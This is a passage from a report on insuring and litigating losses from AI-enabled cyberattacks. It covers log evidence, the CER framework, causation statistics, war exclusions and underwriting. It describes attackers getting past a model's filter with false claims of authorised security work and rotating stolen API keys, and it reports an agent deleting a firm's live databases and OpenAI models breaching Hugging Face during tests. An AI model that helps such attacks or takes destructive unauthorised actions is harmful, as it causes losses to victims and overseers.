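The company that hosts the model can see much more. It has the account's name, payment details and internet addresses, and it may have everything the attacker typed and the model wrote back. An agent also sends the model the result of each command so that the model can choose the next one. The hosting company's logs may therefore contain the names of the parts maker's servers and pieces of its files.

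Investigators can connect the two sets of records by looking for the same commands at the same times in both. A few hundred matches in a row would leave little doubt that the records are connected. Anthropic summarized the activity on each of the 832 accounts in its study of banned users, so a company can reconstruct a good deal of what happened on an account if it chooses to investigate.

But somebody has to know to look for a match. According to the programmer Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, without realising that its own models were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI linked an attack on software in its own network to its hacking tests. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some keys its investigators had found, learned that Hugging Face had already done so,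 and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

The two companies were on good terms. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A victim about to sue can't expect the same help, because the company with the best evidence is the one that would have to pay.

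The parts maker can write to the AI company and demand that it keep its logs, then sue and ask a court to order their disclosure. In May 2025 a federal judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. But the parts maker has to know which company to write to, and write in time. AI companies delete many conversations after a fixed period, and some business customers negotiate contracts under which the company stores almost nothing. If the AI company deletes logs after 30 days and the parts maker's investigators take six weeks to suspect an AI agent, the record of how the attacker got in will already be gone.

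If a company deliberately destroys logs when it expects a lawsuit, a judge may tell the jury to assume that the logs were damaging. Routine deletion before anybody complains is usually lawful, so an AI company might prefer to keep logs only briefly. But it would then lose evidence that its filter repeatedly refused the attacker or that the attacker lied convincingly.

Victims can start with AI companies' threat reports. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes technical traces of several groups, including internet addresses that some of them used, and a firm can search its own logs for these traces. A match is only weak evidence, because unrelated people can use the same address through a cloud or proxy service. The reports also usually leave out victims' names, and each AI company sees only how its own models are used. The most capable attackers may use open models or other providers to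 avoid being watched, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*.

Payment records show whose card paid for an account, but not who used the account, and the card may be stolen. Ransom payments can be more useful because many cryptocurrencies record every transfer publicly, so investigators can sometimes follow a payment to an exchange that knows its customer's name. The parts maker paid no ransom, but if one of the other 11 victims did, investigators might identify the attacker for all of them by tracing that payment.

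### False trails

If the attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it himself, no AI company has a log of how he used it. Unless the police seize his machine, the parts maker will probably never learn which model he used, and neither it nor its insurer will have anyone to sue but him.

Stolen accounts are worse in one way, because the evidence points to an innocent firm. Anthropic lists "cover" among what criminals gain from a stolen AI key, since the activity appears to come from the key's owner. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) attacked European political parties, media organisations and their suppliers. For a month he used only stolen keys, rotating them so that his requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. He got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. If the parts maker's attacker had done this, the AI company's records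 would identify an uninvolved customer, which would have to show from its own records that it hadn't sent the requests.

Some attackers buy access from resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to frontier models and spread the traffic across large networks of fraudulent accounts. The customers it describes are AI laboratories that copy Anthropic's models, but a criminal could use a similar service. The evidence of one attack might then be scattered across dozens of accounts that unrelated customers also use.

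Someone who buys access to an AI model may not know which model he is using. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to its model, Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. An attacker who bought access this way could name the wrong company even in a full confession.

Attackers also combine models. The hacktivist had agents vet findings from several models. The parts maker's attacker could have used the hosted model to get in, then switched to an open-weight model when the hosted one refused to disable the servers. In that case, the AI company would deny responsibility for the $1.48 million of lost profit, and the parts maker would reply that the attacker couldn't have disabled the servers without getting in first.

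### The CER framework

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CER for judging whether an AI loss can support an insurance claim. An assessor gives separate scores from 0 to 3 for control boundary, evidence reconstruction and insurance response.

CER covers losses to which the policyholder's own AI system contributed materially. It leaves out attacks in which only the attacker used AI, so it doesn't apply to the parts maker. But it can be used to assess the AI company's claim on its tech E&O policy, because the company built and sold the system and CER counts misuse by a legitimate user as one way for a system to fail.

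The control score depends on what the company had stopped the model from doing. A ban on crime in the terms of use scores 0 by itself because nothing enforces it, and human review counts only in part. The AI company's filter did enforce a limit, but the attacker got past it by lying, so it probably scores 1, the score for a boundary that users can bypass. The assessor also scores the protection against the model misbehaving without an attacker and against outsiders manipulating it, then keeps the lowest of the three scores, so good protection against those failures wouldn't raise the 1. Leung and colleagues gave PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its live databases, a 0 because only an instruction protected the data from the agent.

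For the evidence score, somebody outside the company must be able to answer five questions from the records, without relying on anyone's memory.

| Question in the framework | Evidence in the invented attack | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What state was the AI system in? | Model version and filter settings | AI company |
| What inputs shaped its behaviour? | The attacker's false story and instructions | AI company |
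| What controls and permissions applied? | The filter's decisions and any staff review of the account | AI company |
| What did it do? | The commands that the model chose | AI company, with matching traces at the parts maker |
| How did that cause the loss? | Disabled servers, stopped production and invoices | Parts maker |

The evidence isn't good enough to support a claim if any of the questions is unanswered. The AI company's logs alone would score 1, because nothing ties them to a business loss. Adding the parts maker's records might raise the score to 2 or 3. The AI company mainly needs a record that nobody can alter, covering the model version, settings, instructions and actions at the time of the attack. It doesn't have to replay the attack or keep a copy of the model.

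The insurance score depends on the policy. A tech E&O policy that doesn't mention AI scores 1 because it is uncertain whether it would cover the loss. A policy with an exclusion that applies scores 0, and one that expressly covers misuse, but with a sublimit, scores 2.

Scores of 1 for control, 2 for evidence and 1 for insurance make the loss what Leung and colleagues call "partially bounded", meaning that the company can prove what happened and may have cover, but its controls were weak. If the parts maker did not share its records, the evidence score would stay at 1 and the loss would be "unreconstructable". Under the framework, the company would need at least 2 on all three parts for the risk to count as properly transferred to an insurer. A check for proof of permission might raise its control score, and a policy that expressly covers misuse would raise its insurance score.

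This method works best when the policyholder wants to prove what its system did, as PocketOS would. It works less well when a hostile user attacks a stranger with an AI model and the stranger sues the AI company. The company would not want to prove what its model did, because the records that raise its evidence score also help the stranger show that the model did the damage. It doesn't need those records to have its defence paid for either, since an allegation of carelessness is usually enough.

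Leung and colleagues recognise a similar problem, which is that policyholders have a reason to keep only favourable records if insurers reward high scores. They suggest outside audits or checks by the insurer. They also advise firms that buy AI to require the vendor by contract to keep logs and produce them after an incident, but that would not help the parts maker, which never bought anything from the AI company. The AI company's liability insurer could partly solve this by making log retention a condition of cover, for at least as long as victims have to sue. Privacy law limits how much personal data a company can keep, though replacing names with codes would help. No one has yet tested CER on a large set of real claims.

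### Would the attack have happened anyway?

Even perfect logs can't show on their own that the model made a difference, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Anthropic calls the extra harm an attacker caused by using AI "uplift", and looks at speed, scale and depth. Uplift isn't the same as the share of the work that the AI did. Anthropic found that a person had directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

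Statistics on many firms can help, but only up to a point. Suppose that 3 in every 100 firms suffered an attack each year before criminals had capable AI, and 6 in 100 do now. If nothing else has changed, the excess share, or the part of today's attacks that AI added, is:

(6 − 3) ÷ 6 = 50%

Half of today's attacks wouldn't have happened without AI, but this doesn't show whether the parts maker is one of the three firms that would have been attacked anyway. Half also falls just short of the usual standard of proof in US civil courts, which is a probability above 50%. The attack rate would have to more than double to meet that standard, for example from 3 in 100 to 7 in 100, which gives an excess share of 57%.

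Courts have used this arithmetic in lawsuits over drugs. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, and a federal appeals court held that their statistical evidence had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

Real figures are harder to interpret. Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Reuters. Treating May as the normal level gives an excess share of 54%. A Marsh executive attributed "a significant number" of the incidents to AI based on signs that attackers had used it, not on an estimate of what would have happened without it. If five of the 57 extra incidents had another cause, such as a newly discovered software flaw, the share would fall below half.

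The excess share can also be too low. If AI helped criminals carry out four new attacks for every 100 firms, while AI defences stopped one of the old ones, the rate would rise from 3 to 6. The excess share would be half, although AI would have caused four of the six attacks.

Another difficulty is that the calculation covers all AI models together. If attackers used one company's models in 40% of the extra attacks, those models would account for only 20% of all attacks. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES recover from its manufacturers according to their market shares when the women couldn't identify which one had made the drug. But DES pills were essentially the same product, whereas AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so a court would probably be reluctant to extend the rule to them.

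The parts maker needs evidence about its own attacker. If the logs show that he asked the model to explain basic networking, he probably couldn't have broken in alone. If he extorted similar firms for years before opening the account, the AI company has a better defence.

In a negligence case the comparison is narrower still, because the court would ask what would have happened if the AI company had been careful, for example by closing the account on the third day, not if its model had never existed. The attacker might have moved to another model. If there was a 70% chance that he would have switched, and a 60% chance that he would then have got in, there was a 42% chance that the parts maker would have suffered the attack anyway. That leaves a 58% chance that the company's carelessness made the difference, which is enough. But if he was 90% likely to switch, that chance falls to 46%, and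 the parts maker could lose the whole claim. As good open-weight models spread, AI companies will be able to argue more often that the attacker would have switched.

The model may also have made an attack worse without causing it. Without the model, the parts maker's attacker might still have stolen the files but never found the servers that schedule production. The AI company's share would then be mainly the lost profit and the overtime, about $1.78 million of the $4.28 million loss.

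### State-backed exclusions

A victim can lose all of its cover if a state was behind the attack. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies starting in March 2023, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026). Lloyd's was worried that a state's attempt to stop another country from functioning could cause losses under many policies at once.

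Insurers responded with many different clauses. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), by Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, sorts them into seven types, four of which Lloyd's members can still use freely. The differences between the clauses would matter if a foreign intelligence service, rather than a criminal, had attacked the parts maker in peacetime.

| Type | What it excludes | Would the parts maker be paid? |
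|---|---|---|
| 1 | All state-backed cyberattacks | No |
| 2 | State-backed attacks in a war, and others that significantly impair a state | Yes, because stopping one factory doesn't impair a state |
| 3 | The same, except for peacetime losses outside the impaired state | Yes |
| 5 | Like 2 or 3, but impairment depends on a state responding with force and on broad damage to infrastructure | Yes |

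The victims of the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign would therefore have lost their cover under a type 1 clause, but most would probably have kept it under the other types. Cover for government agencies is less certain, because spying on them might harm a state's security.

Since January 2025, Lloyd's has required members that cover cyberattacks in a conventional war to do so expressly, for example in a separate product. The insurer Canopius now sells such cover, according to Insurance Age's *Canopius launches cyber war product to cover against state-sponsored attacks*. The product also covers state-sponsored attacks that significantly affect a country's operations in peacetime.

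The clauses differ on how to decide whether a state was responsible. Under an early model clause, Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, the main factor was whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located had blamed another state. Until it did, the insurer could rely on any objectively reasonable inference that a state was responsible. The insurer could therefore refuse a victim's claim because of an inference that the victim's own government hadn't confirmed.

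The association's later wording is more even-handed. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (January 2023), which matches the description of type 3, has the insurer and the policyholder both consider the "objectively reasonable evidence" available to them, which may but need not include an official government statement. The insurer still has to prove its case. The association also publishes versions without the attribution paragraph, according to Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*. If the affected government takes too long or can't decide on attribution, Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) requires the insurer to prove it from other evidence.

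Under the 2023 wording, the insurer also has to show that the attacker was a state or acted under a state's direction or control. One of Anthropic's 2026 cases shows how hard this could be. A group of Chinese-speaking operators targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign governments, and collected material that matched the priorities of state intelligence. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a security company. The group might have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or practising.

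Investigators used to treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a state was behind it, because only well-funded groups could run large, complex operations. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable sign, because criminals and lone activists can now do similar work with AI agents. States also imitate criminals. TechTarget's *Why cyber insurance won't cover the next generation of attacks* reports that Microsoft found Chinese state-linked attackers had adopted ransomware methods to hide who they were.

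An attacker's own claim isn't conclusive either. In March 2026 Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed responsibility for an attack on the medical device maker Stryker and said it had wiped more than 200,000 devices and systems. The attack disrupted Stryker's orders and manufacturing for three weeks, according to DCOD's *Cyberassurance* (2026). The group described it as retaliation connected with the conflict in the Middle East, so an insurer could have argued that it was part of a war. No court had to decide whether it was, because Stryker insured itself.

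Meanwhile the victim has bills to pay, and Simmons & Simmons expect some insurers to pay for the initial response while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim. A parts maker in that position might spend $1.2 million on remediation without knowing whether its insurer will cover its lost profit.

### The Merck case

The best-known court ruling on a state's role in a cyberattack did not decide who carried out the attack. It concerned Merck's claim for losses from NotPetya, malware that reached the company's network through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end. Merck claimed under 26 property policies with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible.

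Merck's policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely responsible for the attack. Merck disputed this. The trial court didn't need to decide who was responsible, and the New Jersey Appellate Division upheld its ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). The judges held that the exclusion required military action, so it didn't apply to an attack on a company that supplied accounting software to civilian businesses, whoever was behind it.

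The insurers had argued that "hostile" included anything a government did out of ill will. The judges rejected this because New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in the policyholder's favour. Eight insurers, with about $699 million at stake, were still contesting the claim at that point. The state Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the parties settled confidentially in January 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

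Merck's win may not help a company whose policy has one of the newer clauses, which expressly name cyber operations. Simmons & Simmons add that an English court might have decided even Merck's case differently. Courts have hardly tested the newer clauses, and the Lloyd's Market Association, in *Cyber war clauses*, declines to advise whether any of them would be effective.

The ruling also matters for AI exclusions. The New Jersey judges cited a 2022 case in which the state's highest court enforced an exclusion for claims "in any way connected with" a company's work in certain New York counties, because the words were broad but clear. Hamilton's exclusion for claims "in any way involving" generative AI has almost the same wording, so a policyholder would have trouble arguing that it doesn't apply to an attack by an AI agent. But the insurer would first have to prove that the attacker used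 an AI agent.

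## What claims data show, and how insurers set terms without enough of it

An insurer that can't tell whether the parts maker's attacker used an AI agent has the same problem with most of its other claims, but it still has to quote a price for next year. The figures insurers have published seem to contradict each other. Claims up to the middle of 2026 include few losses that anyone can trace to AI, while some insurers and brokers saw a jump in October and attributed much of it to AI.

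### Claims up to mid-2026

Coalition's briefing *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) uses claims from the insurer's more than 110,000 policyholders to show where AI has driven up claims and where it hasn't yet. It reports that the overall frequency of claims stayed fairly stable from 2022 to 2025. The exception was business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into an email inbox. These claims became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and have kept rising in 2026.

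Woods thinks AI is part of the reason, because this crime used to take a lot of manual work, such as writing convincing messages and reading through stolen mailboxes. He points to EvilTokens, an AI-enabled phishing service that appeared in February 2026. EvilTokens can't explain a rise that began in 2025, though other tools might. The claims records show only that attackers got into more inboxes.

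Email compromise is also among the crimes with lower average losses. The table uses Coalition's 2025 figures from Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). The last column multiplies frequency by average loss.

| Type of claim | Claims per 100 policyholders | Average loss | Expected loss per policyholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email compromise | 0.47 | $27,000 | $127 |
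| Transfer fraud | 0.42 | $141,000 | $592 |
| Ransomware | 0.32 | $262,000 | $838 |

A 30% rise in email compromise would add only $38, or 2.4%, to the total of $1,557. The indirect effect could be larger, because 52% of transfer frauds began with a criminal getting into an inbox, and a 30% rise in those frauds would add another $73. But in 2025 email compromise became 15% more frequent while transfer fraud became 18% less frequent, so the extra break-ins had not yet led to more thefts.

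Larger firms show a similar pattern. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) covers the insurer's claims from January 2024 to June 2026, from firms with average revenue of $2.04 billion. In the first half of 2026, no claim showed evidence of a fully automated attack or of a software flaw discovered by a frontier model. Resilience thinks AI has mainly made social engineering more convincing. Social engineering caused 85.3% of its losses in that half-year, up from 46.9% a year earlier.

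The money lost to social engineering fell despite that increase. The table gives amounts per 100 policies, calculated from Resilience's published percentages.

| Per 100 policies | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 33.7 | 45.9 |
| Claims that led to a loss | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Average loss on those claims | $784,000 | $470,000 |
| Total losses | $1.93m | $0.73m |
| Losses from social engineering | $0.90m | $0.63m |

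Social engineering's share of losses rose because other losses fell faster, especially those that began at a supplier. The number of claims rose mainly because of lawsuits over how firms collect personal data, which are unrelated to break-ins. The 2026 losses will probably grow as open claims develop, so the fall may be smaller than it looks.

Loss figures also miss attacks in which the stolen money is recovered. The finance chief of one Resilience client wired money for an invented acquisition after an audio call on which AI-generated voices imitated his chief executive and a well-known lawyer. Resilience recovered all of the money, so one of the clearest uses of AI in its claims caused almost no loss.

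At-Bay (2026) suspects that AI contributed to a rise in financial fraud, but most of the rise came before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. At-Bay's index of fraud frequency rose from 100 in 2021 to 140 in 2022, then to 158 by 2025.

At-Bay also counted 44 ransomware groups behind its customers' claims in 2025, up from 16 in 2021, and concludes that AI has let more people carry out ransomware attacks. The count could also have risen because gangs often split up or change their names, and because an insurer with more customers will encounter more gangs. Resilience cites contrary evidence from the security firm Check Point, which found that the ten largest groups are now responsible for about 71% of ransomware victims, up from 57% a year earlier.

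### The surge in October 2026

The rise from 48 incidents in late May to 105 in late October among Marsh's clients is too large to be chance if incidents arrive independently at a steady rate. But incidents often cluster, because one new software flaw can expose many firms in the same week. The figures Reuters published include neither the number of clients nor the amounts they lost, so nobody can calculate a rate or a cost from them. Marsh's Meredith Schnur also attributed the rise to victims taking longer to contain attacks.

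Two of Japan's biggest property insurers reported an even sharper rise. Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber claim notifications in October, and Sompo's claims ran at 2.5 times their average for the year to September, according to The Straits Times' *AI-fuelled cyberattacks drive claims surge at Japan insurers* (2026). A notification is a policyholder's first report that something may have gone wrong, and many never lead to a payment. The parts maker would send one on the first day, months before anybody knew the size of its loss.

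Tokio Marine expects its losses for the year to stay within its original plan. One month of claims at three times the usual rate would add two months' worth to the year, or 17%. If the rate stayed that high from October through March, when the company's financial year ends, the year's total claims would double. The company therefore seems to expect either a short surge or small claims.

Sophos and Huntress saw no surge, reporting flat October counts in the Reuters survey. This may be because attackers go mainly after firms with poor defences, which would be less common among a security company's customers.

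Most of the claims studies end before the autumn, so they don't contradict the October figures. Insurers won't know what the October attacks cost until well into 2027.

Statistics about AI can also change meaning as people repeat them. Digital Insurance (2026) credits the reinsurer Swiss Re with finding that AI enabled one in four breaches in the first half of 2026, but Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* describes AI-related cyber claims as limited. Both could be true, because a breach can count as AI-enabled even if the attacker only used a chatbot to correct spelling.

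### Losses recorded under other names

Allianz Commercial published a report on this problem in November 2026. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's yearly survey, but AI would not make the top 20 causes of loss in Allianz's claims data. The head of Allianz's AI claims centre considers the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg" (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*).

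Allianz sorts AI losses into four classes, and misuse mostly belongs in the third.

| Class | Part played by AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | An AI system's own output or action causes the harm | A driver-assistance system allegedly misses a vehicle in its blind spot |
| AI-related | AI matters, but the loss comes from legal, management or supplier problems | Shareholders sue a company that exaggerated its use of AI |
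| AI-accelerated | Criminals use AI to attack or defraud on a larger scale | The attack on the parts maker |
| AI-dependency | Something else fails, and reliance on AI makes the loss worse | A retailer's system outage forces its warehouses back to paper |

These classes would be a big improvement on having no record, but they show how AI contributed, not how much. A phishing email that a criminal polished with a chatbot and a three-week campaign run by an AI agent would both count as AI-accelerated. The same attack can also appear twice in the data, if the parts maker's insurer records an accelerated loss and the AI company's insurer later records a direct or AI-related one.

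Allianz's other evidence has a similar weakness. According to IT-Online, the number of incidents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative counts each year grew from 179 in 2023 to 307 a year later, and reached 453 in 2025. Those are reports about AI of every kind, and the count would rise with more reporting even if nothing else changed. The FBI put the cost of AI-related cybercrime to Americans at $893 million in 2025, but it relies largely on victims' complaints, and victims often don't know whether the criminal used AI.

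### Why the data stay scarce

Claims systems usually have no field for AI, and a claims handler has no reason to check whether the attacker used it when the answer doesn't affect the payment. According to Hinton, most insurers aren't set up to track AI claims, though Allianz is building a system that would sort them by cause across all its types of insurance.

Insurers also see only a small part of the damage. The Bank for International Settlements cites an estimate that cyber insurance covers only 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. Swiss Re estimates that 60% to 70% of large companies have cyber insurance, but only 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized firms and 5% to 10% of the very smallest. If AI lets criminals attack small firms that used to be too much trouble, much of the increase in attacks will hit firms that mostly lack cyber insurance.

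Policyholders fare much better. The broker Willis found that insurance adequately covered more than 95% of average data breach losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). The study looked at claims, so it left out everyone without a policy.

Many victims never disclose an attack. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point out that US law long required reports mainly when personal information was stolen. Even insurers may avoid keeping detailed records of an incident, because people suing the policyholder might obtain them. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes cases where lawyers supplied by the insurer stopped forensic firms from sharing their findings with the victim. This left the victim with less evidence of its own negligence on file, but also less idea of how to prevent another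 attack.

Old data is a problem because criminals change their methods when their targets improve their defenses. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, which rose so fast that they surprised insurers and led to large premium increases.

AI models change even faster than criminals' habits. An insurer that sets prices in January 2027 may rely mostly on claims from 2025, since many from 2026 will still be open. The attackers behind those 2025 claims could not have used Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic unveiled in 2026 that finds unknown software flaws in hours. By the time the 2026 claims are final, criminals will have newer models.

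### Getting better data

Insurers can pool their claims. Willis's study covered 5,500 claims from 95 countries between January 2013 and January 2026, but that is only about 420 a year, and most were made before criminals had capable AI agents. Swiss Re's in-house database represents about 70% of the global cyber insurance market. It mainly describes what insurers have covered, which is useful because a count of attacks means little without the number of firms that could have been attacked.

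Pooling more claims won't show whether attackers used AI if nobody recorded it, so the pool's members would have to start asking about AI in the same way. A simple version of the question would have four answers: confirmed by the AI company's records, likely based on the victim's logs, no sign of AI, and not investigated. Without the fourth answer, thousands of unexamined claims would look like attacks that didn't involve AI.

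Compulsory reporting would cover victims who have no insurance. A 2022 federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, provides for such reports in some industries. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) discusses a California law that requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and their safeguards. Neither law is designed to give insurers data on what AI-enabled attacks cost. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the one to which pilots report safety problems. Victims may report more candidly to such a system, but they can't report which model an attacker used if they don't know.

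AI companies have evidence that insurers lack. In the invented attack, the AI company's logs show one account probing 40 firms and getting into 12, but not what the break-ins cost the victims. The victims' insurers know most of the costs but can't tell that the 12 claims came from the same attack. If both sides sent their lists to a neutral body, it could work out that the attacker succeeded against 30% of the targets, at an average cost of $1.25 million per break-in.

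The AI company's lawyers would probably object, because each match would also show an insurer whom to sue. The body could publish only totals, or a law could keep the matches out of court, but then victims would lose evidence they need. The results would still miss attacks with open-weight models, so they would undercount attacks. Even so, insurers would probably learn more about misuse from matching than from either pooling or victims' reports, and nobody seems to be doing it.

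### Underwriting an AI company

Underwriting is deciding whether to cover a customer, at what price and on what conditions. An underwriter can assess an AI company's precautions without a long loss history, much as a fire insurer can inspect a building that has never burned. No insurer seems to have published underwriting criteria for misuse of a frontier model, but the invented attack suggests what they might be.

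| What the insurer examines | What it would ask for | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Proof of identity before the model helps with security testing | Testers can try to open accounts with false details |
| Safeguards | Results of tests in which experts try to get past the filters | Testers can repeat them on the current model |
| Monitoring | The share of abusive accounts that the company finds | Planted test accounts show part of this |
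| Response | Time from first alert to closed account, and to warning victims | Little without the company's records |
| Open-weight releases | Tests of the model with its safeguards removed | Anyone can test the files, but nobody can follow their use |

Testing is the strongest part of this list. Trout argues that the lack of past losses matters less for AI than it did for early nuclear power, because experts can cheaply red-team a live AI system, meaning they attack it to see what happens. For misuse, testers could falsely tell the model in many different ways that it was helping with authorised security work, and count how often it complied.

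The result needs careful reading because a criminal can keep trying. Suppose the filter accepts 5% of false stories. An attacker who tries 20 unrelated stories has a 64% chance that at least one will work, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. If the company suspends an account after three refusals, the chance falls to 14%, but the attacker can then open another account unless the identity check stops him. The three-refusal limit may also be too strict for honest testers. An underwriter who scored each safeguard separately would miss how much they depend on each other.

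Response time can have a large effect on losses. The invented attacker got into 12 firms in 21 days and caused about $15 million of damage. If he worked at a steady pace, closing his account after three days would have limited him to about two firms and $2.1 million. An insurer could offer a lower premium to a company that closes abusive accounts within a day of an alert. The insurer would need to check response times in the company's logs, because the company might count only the alerts it handled quickly.

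Open-weight models need different treatment because the developer can't stop misuse by closing accounts after release. At-Bay's researchers had an AI agent, powered by a model running on an ordinary consumer computer, build malicious software and use it against a practice target. An insurer could test the model files before release and charge for each release separately, or exclude open-weight models altogether. The risk also continues after the policy year, because people can keep using a downloaded model indefinitely.

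Many of these checks depend on information that AI companies keep private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of misuse and other risks. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly examine particular systems. At the second, they see more private information and look at the company as a whole. An insurer would probably need this second level to verify monitoring and response times. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

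Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and filters. They recommend that audit findings expire automatically when their assumptions stop being true. An insurer would therefore need the right to test again after each major release. Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them, a risk an insurer could reduce by choosing and paying the auditor itself.

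Breaking a condition of cover shouldn't necessarily cancel the policy. If the AI company promised to close abusive accounts within a day and took a week, its insurer might refuse to pay, leaving the parts maker to sue a company with no insurance. Raising the company's retention instead would punish the company and leave most of the money available to victims.

Existing products do little of this for frontier AI companies. CSIS says Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how firms manage AI, and Munich Re has insured the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Munich Re's approach is the better model because it tests the system instead of relying on the customer's answers, but a mortgage tool does one task and has no hostile users. The insurer CFC added express AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist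 AI products like these at $25 million to $50 million per customer, but doesn't describe any of them as testing a frontier developer's defences against criminals.

Insurers of potential victims are further ahead because they can look for weak points from outside. Trout reports that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. Sompo planned to start a service in December 2026 that monitors the internet for its customers' vulnerabilities. If AI agents mostly speed up the exploitation of known weaknesses, finding those weaknesses first could prevent many claims, whichever model the attackers use.

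### Whether insurers' terms reduce harm

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect insurance for AI to grow as cyber insurance did, and consider worries about whether AI can be insured exaggerated or unwarranted. Schwarcz and Wolff don't dispute that cyber insurance grew, but they argue that it did little to make anyone more secure.

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and charge careful firms less. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers instead relied on long questionnaires, which can't show whether a firm has set up its security properly. A firm may honestly report that it requires a second proof of identity at login but forget that some old accounts can log in without one. Most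 insurers ended up setting prices by revenue and industry, so firms learned that better security wouldn't make their insurance cheaper. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same to happen with AI insurance and want regulators to require tests, audits and reports of harm.

In his 2025 article, Trout accepts that insurance encourages carelessness, but argues that it can still reduce harm if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh that effect. This is more likely when firms were taking too little care to begin with. He thinks frontier AI companies take too little care because they are racing each other for customers and because each company's safety research also benefits its competitors. Trout now works for the insurance startup AIUC, but did the research before he joined.

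His conditions are demanding. Insurers must keep testing as the technology changes, require a minimum standard of safety before they sell a policy, and share incident data. The law must also make clear who is liable, or insurers may find it cheaper to pay for good lawyers than for safety. He adds that even a crude premium can help, because a company that pays more as it grows has a reason to be careful about growing.

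Claims data support Schwarcz and Wolff's explanation of why prices follow company size. In 2025 Chubb received about ten claims per 100 policies from large companies, just over five from medium-sized ones and one from small ones, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). The average claim was about $759,000 for medium-sized firms and $142,000 for small ones. The expected cost per policy was therefore about $38,000 for medium-sized firms and $1,400 for small ones, a 27-fold difference. No single precaution is likely to change the expected cost that much, so an insurer can stay in business while mostly ignoring precautions when it sets prices.

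Insurers have also started learning which precautions work, as the officials in 2012 hoped. At-Bay ranks email security products by its customers' claims. But a Sophos product jumped from last place to first between two rankings, so either the products change very fast or the rankings depend heavily on chance. At-Bay also sells security services, so it has an interest in telling customers that their old products aren't good enough. Resilience reports that 85.2% of its clients now have backups that an attacker can't alter, up from 79.9% a year earlier. Clients report this themselves, which is the weakness Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

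The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, says the evidence suggests that insurers influence their customers' security. Its latest report on the subject, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), notes that many firms underinvest in security, which is when Trout expects insurers to help. But influence on security is weaker evidence than a fall in losses, and the industry has an interest in concluding that insurers help.

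Competition limits what insurers can demand. Cyber insurance prices have fallen four years in a row, by about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, according to Swiss Re, because insurers want to sell more cover than firms want to buy. A firm that dislikes one insurer's security requirements can often find another with fewer. After the October surge, Tokio Marine said it might cap payouts or tighten terms for some customers. Insurers seem to become strict mainly after losing money, as they did after the ransomware losses of 2019 and 2020.

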